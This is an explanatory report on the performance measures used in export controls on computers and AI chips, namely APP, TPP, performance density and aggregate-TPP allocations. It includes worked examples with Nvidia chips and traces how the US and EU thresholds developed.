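In December 2005 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international group that coordinates export controls, agreed to replace composite theoretical performance (CTP) with adjusted peak performance (APP). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted APP in April 2006.

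One problem with CTP was that it counted arithmetic on short numbers. By then cheap processors had built-in instructions for such arithmetic, mainly for sound and video, and counting it overstated these machines' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also gave similar ratings to computers made from mass-market processors and to specially ordered vector machines, which BIS considered more important for national security.

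A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. On some scientific problems, it could sustain a much larger share of its peak speed than an ordinary processor. BIS's definition requires at least two vector arithmetic units and at least eight registers (small storage areas inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers.

To calculate APP, a company counts how many floating-point additions and multiplications each processor can do per clock cycle on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the count by the clock speed to get a rate R in trillions per second, then multiplies R by a weight W and adds up the processors:

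APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). BIS chose the weights after looking at applications and a standard benchmark, High Performance Linpack, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an R of zero.

For example, an ordinary processor with two cores that each do four 64-bit operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles per second has an R of 2 × 4 × 3 billion = 24 billion operations per second, or 0.024 trillion. Its APP is 0.3 × 0.024 = 0.0072 WT. The threshold in 2006 was 0.75 WT, so a machine would have needed 105 of these processors to exceed it. With vector processors of the same speed, 35 would have been enough.

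APP and TPP both use the theoretical peak, count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and rely on what the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure". The notes on TPP say "in annual or brochure", which is probably a miscopying of that phrase from the 2006 notes on APP. TPP has no equivalent of APP's weights, so it makes no allowance for how much of the peak a design can sustain in practice.

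BIS set the level at 0.75 WT because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. It told companies to add up processors only if they shared memory or were joined by specially designed hardware, not if they were connected by local networks or software. BIS expected about 90% fewer licence applications for high-performance computers over the next six months, a drop of only six applications. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the new level, like earlier ones, did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 law.

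CTP did not disappear at once, because BIS kept it in 2006 for a few entries on microprocessors and chip technology.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and ECCN 4A003

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and replaced CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom members could block one another's exports, but Wassenaar members cannot. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each then decides under its own law what to license. They report some sales and refusals to one another, but one member can still sell what another has refused to sell. The arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia and most of the European Union, but not China.

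Wassenaar now controls computers with an APP above 70 WT, which is 93 times the 2006 threshold. The United States implements this control in ECCN 4A003.b. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule gave the US limit as 29 WT, "soon to be 70 WT". The new figure reached US law in February 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the remaining decisions that Wassenaar members had made in December 2021. The United States controls these computers for national security reasons and requires a licence to export them to almost every country, although a licence exception named after APP lifts the requirement for many of them.

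Some governments outside the arrangement also use APP. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department lists software for developing or producing computers above 24 WT, a lower limit than the one for the computers themselves. Officials have amended that line six times since 2009.

### The A100, H100 and H20 under both measures

The table gives the APP and TPP of the same three Nvidia chips. The APP figures are based on commonly cited peak rates for 64-bit arithmetic, and the TPP values come from the previous section.

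| Chip | 64-bit rate (trillions of operations per second) | APP (WT) | Share of the 70 WT threshold | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 4% | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100 | 34 | 10.2 | 15% | 15,824 | 330% |
| H20 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 2,368 | 49% |

The APP column uses the weight of 0.3 because Nvidia's GPUs apply each instruction to groups of 32 numbers, fewer than the 64 in the definition of a vector processor. BIS wrote that definition with a different kind of machine in mind, so the weight is somewhat debatable. At 0.9, the H100 would have an APP of 30.6 WT, still less than half the threshold.

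The H100 has 34 times the APP of the H20 but less than 7 times the TPP, because Nvidia cut the H20's 64-bit arithmetic far more than its 16-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit cut hardly matters for training or running neural networks, so the TPP ratio is a much better measure of how the chips compare on that work. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero however fast it was at 16 bits, and so would any number of such chips combined.

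Some AI servers do exceed the APP threshold. A server with eight H100s joined by Nvidia's high-speed links has a combined APP of 81.6 WT, which is above the threshold because Nvidia also sells the H100 for scientific simulation and gave it fast 64-bit units. Eight A100s have a combined APP of only 23.3 WT, and eight H20s only 2.4 WT.

The two thresholds are closer than the table suggests when both are expressed in TPP. A machine without vector processors reaches 70 WT at about 233 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Multiplying that rate, in trillions, by 64 gives a TPP of 14,933. A single H100 has a higher TPP than that machine, but it does most of its arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which APP doesn't count.

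### When both tests apply

The overlap confused exporters after the 2022 rule. The commenter who mentioned 29 WT complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not said whether the limit in 4A003.b or the one in the new chip entries applied to exports to China. BIS answered in 2023 that TPP rates a single chip, while APP rates many chips together.

BIS added a paragraph, 4A003.z, for computers that fall under the older entry and also meet the specifications of 4A090. The eight-chip H100 server would be one of them. A single A100 is enough for a computer to meet the specifications of 4A090, even though the chip's APP is tiny.

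In 2023, the rules used TPP for single chips and APP for totals across many chips. That distinction is less accurate now because the 2026 rules also use TPP for totals.

### A TPP test in the European Union

The EU has adopted the US formula. Entry 3A501.a.16 of the *EU list of dual use items* (2025) covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and entry 4A507 covers computers that contain one. Of the chips in the previous section's table, the H100, H200, MI325X, B200 and B300 are above this limit, while the A100, RTX 4090 and H20 are below it. The EU entry has no lower tier for chips with a high performance density.

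The notes follow the American ones almost word for word, with "a manual or brochure" in place of the misprint, but they contain a mistake of their own. According to the notes, a chip can reach 6,000 with either 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first figure is right, but the second gives only 4,800 and should be 375 trillion. The 300 is presumably left over from the US text. The mistake matters because the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so a company that relied on the example would classify it as controlled, although the formula gives 4,992, which is too low.

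The EU's new entry does not mean that Wassenaar has adopted TPP. Hamamoto (2026), in *EU 500-Series Controls Explained*, a column from a seller of compliance software, says that the 5 in 3A501 marks a control the EU added on its own, whereas a 0 in that position marks one from Wassenaar. The official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the changes more loosely to "decisions and commitments" that member states made within the international regimes. The two accounts are compatible if the "commitments" include measures that some members support but the whole group has not agreed on. Consensus on controls like these would be hard to reach because Russia is a member of Wassenaar.

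The practical effect is also narrower than that of the US rule. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a general authorisation already permits exports of most listed items to the United States, Japan, Britain and five other countries. Britain has expanded its own controls at the same time, and EMSNow advises exporters to check where the scope and thresholds differ.

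### The definition of a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created another measure in October 2022, in the same rule as the first controls on AI chips. It required licences for many items that exporters knew were going into a supercomputer in China. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. In 2023 BIS extended this control to other countries under a US arms embargo.

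About 2,940 H100s would reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. Their aggregate TPP is about 46.5 million, nearly four times the 12 million limit in the November 2026 rule. The definition has no weights and counts every processor in the space, so it covers clusters that APP would leave out.

The volume limit is meant to separate a supercomputer from a large data centre with the same number of processors. An operator could avoid the definition by spreading the machines over a larger space, but fast chips have made this difficult. BIS's example rack takes up 104 cubic feet, so 400 racks fit within the limit. If each held just one server with eight H100s, the 3,200 chips would still meet the definition. The same layout with A100s, which are less than a third as fast at 64 bits, would reach only about 31 petaflops.

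| Measure | In use | What it rates | Arithmetic it counts | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP | Until 2006 for computers | A whole computer | All lengths, with 8-bit operations at 5/12 of 64-bit ones | 190,000 MTOPS (tier 3, from 2002) |
| APP | Since 2006 | A whole computer | 64 bits or more, weighted 0.9 or 0.3 | Above 70 WT |
| Supercomputer definition | Since 2022 | A system within 41,600 cubic feet | 64-bit or 32-bit | 100 or 200 petaflops |
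| TPP (US) | Since 2023 | One chip | Any length, taking the highest result | 4,800 |
| TPP (EU) | Since 2025 | One chip | Any length, taking the highest result | 6,000 |
| Aggregate TPP (US) | Since 2026 for remote access | The chips in a data centre | Any length, taking the highest result for each chip | Above 12 million |

TPP counts operations on short numbers again because neural networks use them and most weapons simulations do not. This could bring back the problem that BIS described in 2006. Makers of ordinary processors are adding faster units for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic so that computers can run AI software without a separate chip. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that BIS left general-purpose processors out of its list of the chips it meant to control. Under the current rule, however, a general-purpose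 processor that exceeded the thresholds would still need a licence.

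## Why did the 2022 test give way to TPP and performance density?

BIS replaced its first test for AI chips after a year. Companies had complained that the required calculation was unclear, and Nvidia had redesigned its chips for China so that they fell outside the test but kept nearly all of their computing power. BIS introduced TPP to clarify the calculation, and dropped a condition about the links between chips to cover Nvidia's redesigned chips. It also added a limit on performance density so that buyers could not switch to a larger number of small chips.

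### The October 2022 test

The first version of ECCN 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 21 October 2022, covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip had to score at least 4,800 in "bits x TOPS", the bit length of an operation multiplied by trillions of operations per second. It also needed an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions across all of the chip's connections except those to volatile memory, such as the DRAM next to the processor. The transfer rate therefore mostly reflected how fast the chip could exchange data with other processors.

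BIS did not explain the two numbers, but they closely match Nvidia's A100, which scores 4,992 and has high-speed links of exactly 600 GB/s. In August 2022, the US government had already told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the H100 or any future chip about as fast as the A100 in both arithmetic and links.

The condition about links made some sense because AI training depends heavily on them, and it also kept gaming cards out of the entry. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, has a TPP of 5,285 but exchanges data with the rest of the computer at only 64 GB/s.

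### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by getting below either one. Nvidia slowed the links and kept the arithmetic speed mostly unchanged. The A800, which became public in November 2022, is an A100 with its high-speed links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, followed in early 2023 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks hardly use.

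The table shows how the four chips scored on the 2022 test, using commonly cited figures. The transfer rate includes each chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, which adds 64 GB/s for the A100 and A800 and 128 GB/s for the H100 and H800.

| Chip | Bits x TOPS (limit 4,800) | Transfer rate in GB/s (limit 600) | Controlled in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
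| H100 | 15,824 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 528 | No |

Nvidia needed a licence to sell the A100 to Chinese companies but not to sell them the H800, which had more than three times the computing power. The entry would not have covered even a chip with ten times the H800's computing power if its transfer rate had stayed below 600 GB/s.

The H800's slower links delay some jobs more than others. Suppose each chip has to send 2 gigabytes to other chips at every step of a training run. An H100 can send 450 GB/s, half of its two-way rate, so this takes 4.4 milliseconds, while an H800 takes 10. If the arithmetic for one step takes 90 milliseconds, the H800 needs 100 milliseconds in total and the H100 needs 94.4, so the H800 takes about 6% longer. If the arithmetic takes only 10 milliseconds, the H800 takes about 39% longer. Developers can reduce the delay by having the chips send data while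 they calculate.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips it did not control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It did not name the chips, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

### What companies told BIS about the arithmetic

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either unknowingly break it or restrict legitimate trade out of caution. BIS disagreed, but it cited the simpler arithmetic in the new 3A090 as one way it was making the rule easier to follow.

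Besides the complaint that "operations" was undefined, one commenter told BIS that the performance calculations in 3A090 were unclear and asked for a formula. BIS agreed, acknowledging that companies could calculate TOPS in several ways and that its notes did not ensure everyone would get the same answer.

The 2022 notes could give very different results for the same chip. BIS set the bit length at the highest of "any input or output" of an operation, and chips that multiply 8-bit integers commonly keep the running total in 32 bits. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 624 by the input length gives 4,992, while multiplying it by the output length gives 19,968. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations come to 4,800, which suggests that it meant the input length.

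Another problem concerned chips with fixed circuits that do not follow a program. BIS called each of their arithmetic units a "primitive computational unit" and credited it with 2N − 1 operations for every N inputs. If N means the number of pairs, this formula works for a unit that multiplies 64 numbers by 64 stored weights and adds up the products, because 64 multiplications and 63 additions make 127 operations. But BIS also said that each stored weight counts as an input, which makes N 128 and credits the same unit with 255 operations. A company that read BIS's note literally would have rated its chip about twice as high as a company that counted pairs, for example at 4,800 instead of 2,400.

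A company also had to sort the parts of its chip into categories, with one sum for units that carried out program instructions and another for other digital units. Analogue units, which represent numbers as electrical or optical signals of varying strength, had no bit length, so BIS told companies to multiply these units' operations by 8.

TPP removed most of these choices. Only multiply-accumulate computations count, only the inputs to the multiplication set the bit length, and one formula applies to every processing unit. BIS said it worked closely on the new notes with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which includes people from industry. The simpler entry may have opened a small gap, because it refers only to chips with digital processing units and so seems to exclude chips that do all their arithmetic with analogue signals.

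When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. The thresholds in the same rule do not include a transfer rate, so the reply may be left over from an earlier draft. The transfer rate remains in another entry, 3A991.p, which covers chips that reach either 150 GB/s or 8 trillion operations per second. 3A991.p requires licences for far fewer destinations than 3A090 does.

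### Which changes widened the control

Replacing bits x TOPS with TPP barely changed which chips were above 4,800. BIS kept that threshold and both of its worked examples, and the A100 comes to 4,992 under either measure. Where the two measures differ, TPP usually gives the lower figure because it ignores the bit length of the output and any operations other than MACs.

BIS widened the control by dropping the transfer-rate condition, which brought in every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, including the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090. It also added a performance-density test, which brought in smaller chips such as Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card with a TPP of only about 1,936.

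BIS also extended the licence requirement, from November 2023, to most countries in three of its country groups, about 40 in all according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS generally presumed that it would approve applications for countries that were not under a US arms embargo, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in an embargoed country or Macau. The requirement for those countries was mainly meant to spot chips on their way to China.

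### Performance density

A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by its "applicable die area", the total area in square millimetres (mm²) of its logic dies that use non-planar transistors. Current flows through a flat layer at the surface of the silicon in older, planar transistors, but through raised fins or thin sheets in non-planar ones, which can therefore be made smaller without leaking too much current. Nearly all AI chips since the late 2010s have used non-planar transistors.

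The area excludes memory dies and logic dies made with planar transistors. Without this restriction, a manufacturer could lower a chip's density by adding a large, cheap, older die to the package. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero and therefore no density, so presumably only the TPP limit of 4,800 matters for it.

The A100 has a die of about 826 mm², so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0. The H100's die is slightly smaller, about 814 mm², and its density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4. A newer manufacturing process let Nvidia fit about 80 billion transistors on the H100, up from 54 billion on the A100, and Nvidia redesigned the Tensor Cores to do more work per cycle.

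BIS said it added performance density to prevent companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined computing power as a restricted one. If a company split the H100's design into equal smaller chips without any losses, each chip's TPP and area would fall in the same proportion, so its performance density would stay the same.

| Number of chips | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Density | Caught by a TPP limit of 4,800 alone? | Caught by the 2023 test? |
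|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 3,956 | 203.5 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 1,978 | 101.75 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1,582 | 81.4 | 19.4 | No | No |

With a TPP limit alone, four chips would have been enough to replace an H100 without a licence. The density test covers the sets of four and eight, but not the set of ten, because BIS applies it only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

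BIS did not explain this floor, but without one the test would cover ordinary consumer products. A hypothetical phone chip that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a 100 mm² die has a TPP of 320, which is too low to be useful for training a large model. But its density is 3.2, which meets one of the density limits in the new entry.

The floor leaves some of the workaround open. Ten small chips need ten packages, more memory and more links than one large chip, and they spend more time exchanging data. A manufacturer could reduce that time with very fast links, which the 2023 test no longer limits.

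### The two tiers of 3A090

The 2023 rule split the entry into two paragraphs. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A chip falls under 3A090.b if it has:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

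The grid below combines the four conditions for chips that manufacturers design or market for data centres.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

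BIS described the chips in 3A090.a as the most powerful and of greatest concern. Those in 3A090.b are weaker, but BIS thought "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use them to train large AI systems.

BIS did not say how it chose 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has that density if its area is about 811 mm². That is close to the area of the A100 and not far from the largest single die that factories can make, about 858 mm². The number may be the density of a full-sized chip that just reaches the TPP limit.

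Some combinations of TPP and density are hard to reach in practice. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a density below 1.6 needs more than 1,500 mm² of advanced silicon, nearly two of the largest possible dies, for about half the arithmetic of an A100. Most manufacturers that want to sell to China without a licence therefore have to stay below 2,400. Between 1,600 and 2,400, a chip needs a density below 3.2, and so an area of more than 500 mm².

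Soon after the rule, Nvidia designed three new data-centre chips for China, each just under the limit that applies to its die size. The L20 has a die of about 609 mm², so its density would reach 3.2 at a TPP of 1,949, and Nvidia set its TPP at about 1,912. The L2's die is only about 295 mm². Its density would exceed 3.2 at a TPP of 1,600, so Nvidia kept its TPP at about 1,544. The H20, the most powerful of the three, has a TPP just below 2,400, and regulators later turned to memory bandwidth to control it.

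| Chip | TPP | Applicable die area (mm²) | Density | 3A090.a or .b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | .a |
| H100, H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | .a |
| L4 | 1,936 | 295 | 6.6 | .a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Outside |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | .a |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside (not for data centres) |

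The H20 uses the same die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic hardware switched off. Unused silicon still counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can lower a chip's performance density without designing a new die. The density limit makes this expensive, because a buyer needs nine L20s to match the TPP of one H100, and those nine chips contain nearly 5,500 mm² of advanced silicon compared with 814 mm² in the H100.

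### Gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centres

Once BIS dropped the transfer rate, the thresholds no longer separated gaming graphics cards from data-centre chips. BIS therefore excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. It wanted to keep the wider limits from covering more and more ordinary chips as they improved, and it asked the public how to exclude others that raise no concern about training large models.

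Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more stay in 3A090.a, but BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing exception for them and for the data-centre chips in 3A090.b. Under the 2023 rule, shipments to China worked as follows:

| Chip | For data centres | Not for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Notify BIS |
| In 3A090.a because of density alone | Licence, presumption of denial | Outside 3A090 |
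| In 3A090.b | Notify BIS | Outside 3A090 |

To use the exception, an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review the notice. If any of them objects, the exporter cannot use the exception. Otherwise, it gets a confirmation number and can ship the whole order without notifying BIS again. Even with a confirmation number, the exporter may not ship to military users or for military purposes.

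Under the exception, a sale therefore goes ahead unless officials act to stop it by a deadline. Officials also learn how many of these chips China is buying. For most of the other countries covered, exporters could use the exception without notifying BIS. In April 2024 BIS gave that part of the exception its own name, Advanced Computing Authorized.

The RTX 4090 qualified for the exception, so Nvidia could have notified BIS about each order. Instead, in December 2023 it released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707, or 93 below the limit. The card's performance density of 7.7 does not matter because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

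The RTX 4090 D and the L20 use the same die design. Nvidia can sell the gaming card in China with about two and a half times the TPP of the data-centre card, because the exclusion depends on what the manufacturer intends and advertises. Nvidia's software licence for its gaming cards forbids their use in data centres, but buyers can ignore it. In late 2023 the trade press reported that workshops in China were moving the processors from RTX 4090s onto boards that fit AI servers. Gaming cards are still poorly suited to large training runs, since they have less memory than data-centre cards and no high-speed links to one another.

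BIS has since limited who can rely on a manufacturer's description. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centres, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the factory or packaging company can show otherwise in one of a few specified ways.

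### The thresholds after November 2026

The limits on TPP and performance density set in October 2023 are still in force. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) revised 3A090.a and added the note about chip factories, and in April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in that note to the end of the year. Neither change affected the limits, and neither did the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

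The November rule did change the licence requirements around the thresholds. It replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS had never enforced, with the earlier list of countries and added five more, including Malaysia and Singapore. Holland & Knight name two licence exceptions that BIS removed at the same time, both from the AI Diffusion Rule. Notified Advanced Computing is not one of them, so an exporter can probably still ship a chip in 3A090.b to China by notifying BIS first.

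## Why limit total processing performance and not the number of chips?

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to one chip at a time, so they do not restrict how many chips a buyer can have once BIS allows the sale. To limit quantities, BIS uses aggregate TPP, the total for all the chips in an order, a country or a data centre. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to explain and check, but the newest AI chips have many times the computing power of older ones that are still in use. BIS has given reasons for the size of some of its limits, but has said much less about why it set them in TPP.

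### How a fixed number of chips grows in power

A limit on the number of chips would count Nvidia's A100 and B200 equally, although the B200 has about seven times the A100's TPP. The table shows how much computing power a country could buy with each generation of chips if a government limited it to 50,000 AI chips and never changed the number. The last column shows how many chips the country could buy under a limit of 790 million TPP, about the total for 50,000 H100s.

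| Chip | Released | TPP of 50,000 chips (millions) | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 250 | 158,253 |
| H100 | 2022 | 791 | 49,924 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,800 | 21,944 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,800 | 14,107 |

Under the limit of 50,000 chips, the computing power the country could buy would grow 11-fold in five years without any government decision. For training in 16-bit numbers, it would grow only about 7-fold, because the B300's high TPP comes from its fast 4-bit mode.

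A limit on the number of chips also gives buyers a reason to choose the fastest ones. Similarly, after Japan agreed in 1981 to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States, its carmakers shifted to larger and more expensive models. Under a TPP limit, a B200 uses up about seven times as much of the allowance as an A100, which removes most of this incentive.

Counting chips can even make a loss of computing power look like a gain. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examines what happens if Nvidia makes more H200s for China while memory is scarce. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the stacks for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. The institute estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s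 for American customers.

China would gain more chips than the United States would lose, 100,000 H200s compared with 75,000 B200s. But the H200s have a combined TPP of 1,582 million and the B200s 2,700 million, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much TPP as China would gain. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output of these stacks, and the loss would be smaller if they could.

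A government could avoid some of these problems by setting a separate limit for each product, such as 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. It would have to add every new chip to the list and decide how to treat small changes to old ones, like the slower links that turned the H100 into the H800. It would also need a way to convert between chips for buyers with several kinds. A TPP total does this with a formula, and it covers chips that did not exist when the government wrote the rule. In its January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS mentioned the H200 and AMD's MI325X only as examples of chips within the limits.

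### H100-equivalents

Totals such as 790 million TPP are hard to picture, so analysts often convert them into a larger unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing them by the TPP of an H100, about 15,824. An A100 is 0.32 H100-equivalents, an H200 is 1 and a B200 is 2.3.

The H100-equivalent is a less exact unit than it looks. A total of 12 million TPP equals 758 of the faster version of the H100 or 992 of the slower plug-in version. The count also depends on how analysts compare chips. A B300 is 3.5 H100-equivalents by TPP but only about 2.3 by its speed at 16 bits. A rule written in H100-equivalents would have to specify the version and the measure of performance, and it would tie the law to one company's product.

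### The allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used limits in aggregate TPP on a large scale in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export chips in 3A090.a to any country. Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from certain countries. With this rule, BIS also wanted to influence where companies built clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

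Companies from 18 low-risk places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could still buy the chips for use there without a licence if they accepted certain conditions. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It set limits on quantity for the rest of the world, including India, Poland and Brazil.

A buyer in one of these countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. The limit covered shipments from all exporters, so the buyer had to certify to each one that the new order would not exceed it. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country reached an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. After that, BIS would refuse. BIS could double the allocation for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

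The limit of 790 million TPP applied to chips in place, so chips that broke or left the country no longer counted. If 1,000 A100s, with a total of 5 million TPP, had worn out in a country that had used up its allocation, the country could have replaced them with 138 B200s. Under a limit on the number of chips, it could have replaced them with 1,000 B200s, which would have had seven times the computing power of the old chips.

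Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users" by accepting strict security rules. A national validated end user had its own allocation in each country where it operated, which rose every quarter:

| Period | Allocation per company and country (millions of TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, 3rd quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
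| 2025, 4th quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, 4th quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The round numbers in the last column are almost certainly where BIS started. All nine TPP figures are exact multiples of 15,825, which is one more than the usual TPP of an H100. The other limits in the rule also come close to round numbers of H100s:

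| Limit | Millions of TPP | Divided by 15,824 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment that exporters had to report under the small-order exception | 3.2 | 202 |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Total at which exporters to low-risk places had to send BIS the buyer's certificate | 253 | 15,988 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,924 |

The allowance for small orders was apparently meant to cover 1,700 H100s, but rounding left it slightly too low. That many chips total 26,900,800 TPP, which is 800 over the limit, or about a twentieth of one chip. A buyer could therefore have bought at most 1,699 under the allowance.

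Cloud companies from the low-risk places could become universal validated end users, with a single authorisation covering data centres in most of the world. BIS limited how they could distribute their total computing power, which it also measured in aggregate TPP. A company could place no more than 25% of its total outside the low-risk places, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

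Limiting the percentage of chips would have been a much weaker restriction. Suppose a company owns 300,000 A100s and 100,000 B200s. If it could put a quarter of its chips outside the low-risk places, it could put all 100,000 B200s there, and with them 71% of its computing power. A limit of a quarter of its aggregate TPP would allow only 35,400 B200s.

### Stated and inferred reasons

According to the rule, BIS analysed how large a cluster developers need to train the largest models and how fast those clusters would grow. It then set the quarterly allocations about 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to require. This implies that BIS thought a leading developer needed about 120,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and would need about 320,000 a year later. BIS also said that the small orders were well below what was needed to train the most advanced models.

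These reasons explain the size of the limits but not the choice of unit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not compare TPP with a count of chips when it set out the allocations. Its question-and-answer web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, does not explain the choice either. The page explains that a validated company's chips do not count against the country's allocation, and that a three-year schedule gives companies predictability.

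BIS probably limited TPP because it wanted to limit how many operations a cluster can do in a given time. In the rule, it called the number of operations in a training run "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Aggregate TPP gives at least a rough measure of how many operations a cluster can do in a given time, while the number of chips doesn't unless one knows which chips they are.

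A limit on the number of chips would also have weakened the 12-month lag. If BIS had written 320,000 chips into the rule for 2027, a company could have filled its allocation with B200s and had 2.3 times the computing power BIS intended. By BIS's figures, the largest clusters were growing about 2.7-fold per year, so switching to B200s would have cut the lag from 12 months to about two.

Convenience was probably another reason. Exporters already had to calculate each chip's TPP to classify it under 3A090, so licence applicants only had to add up the numbers. BIS told them to enter the aggregate TPP for each item in the application and attach a purchase order, so that it could keep a public tally for each country.

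BIS never used the tally. It last updated the country table on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The allocations stayed in the regulations until the remote access rule removed them in November 2026. In June 2026 Holland & Knight (2026) described the resulting confusion, which a GAO decision had made worse even though GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. Because the tally was never used, nobody knows how well country limits in TPP would have worked, or whether BIS could have kept accurate totals.

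### The limit on remote access

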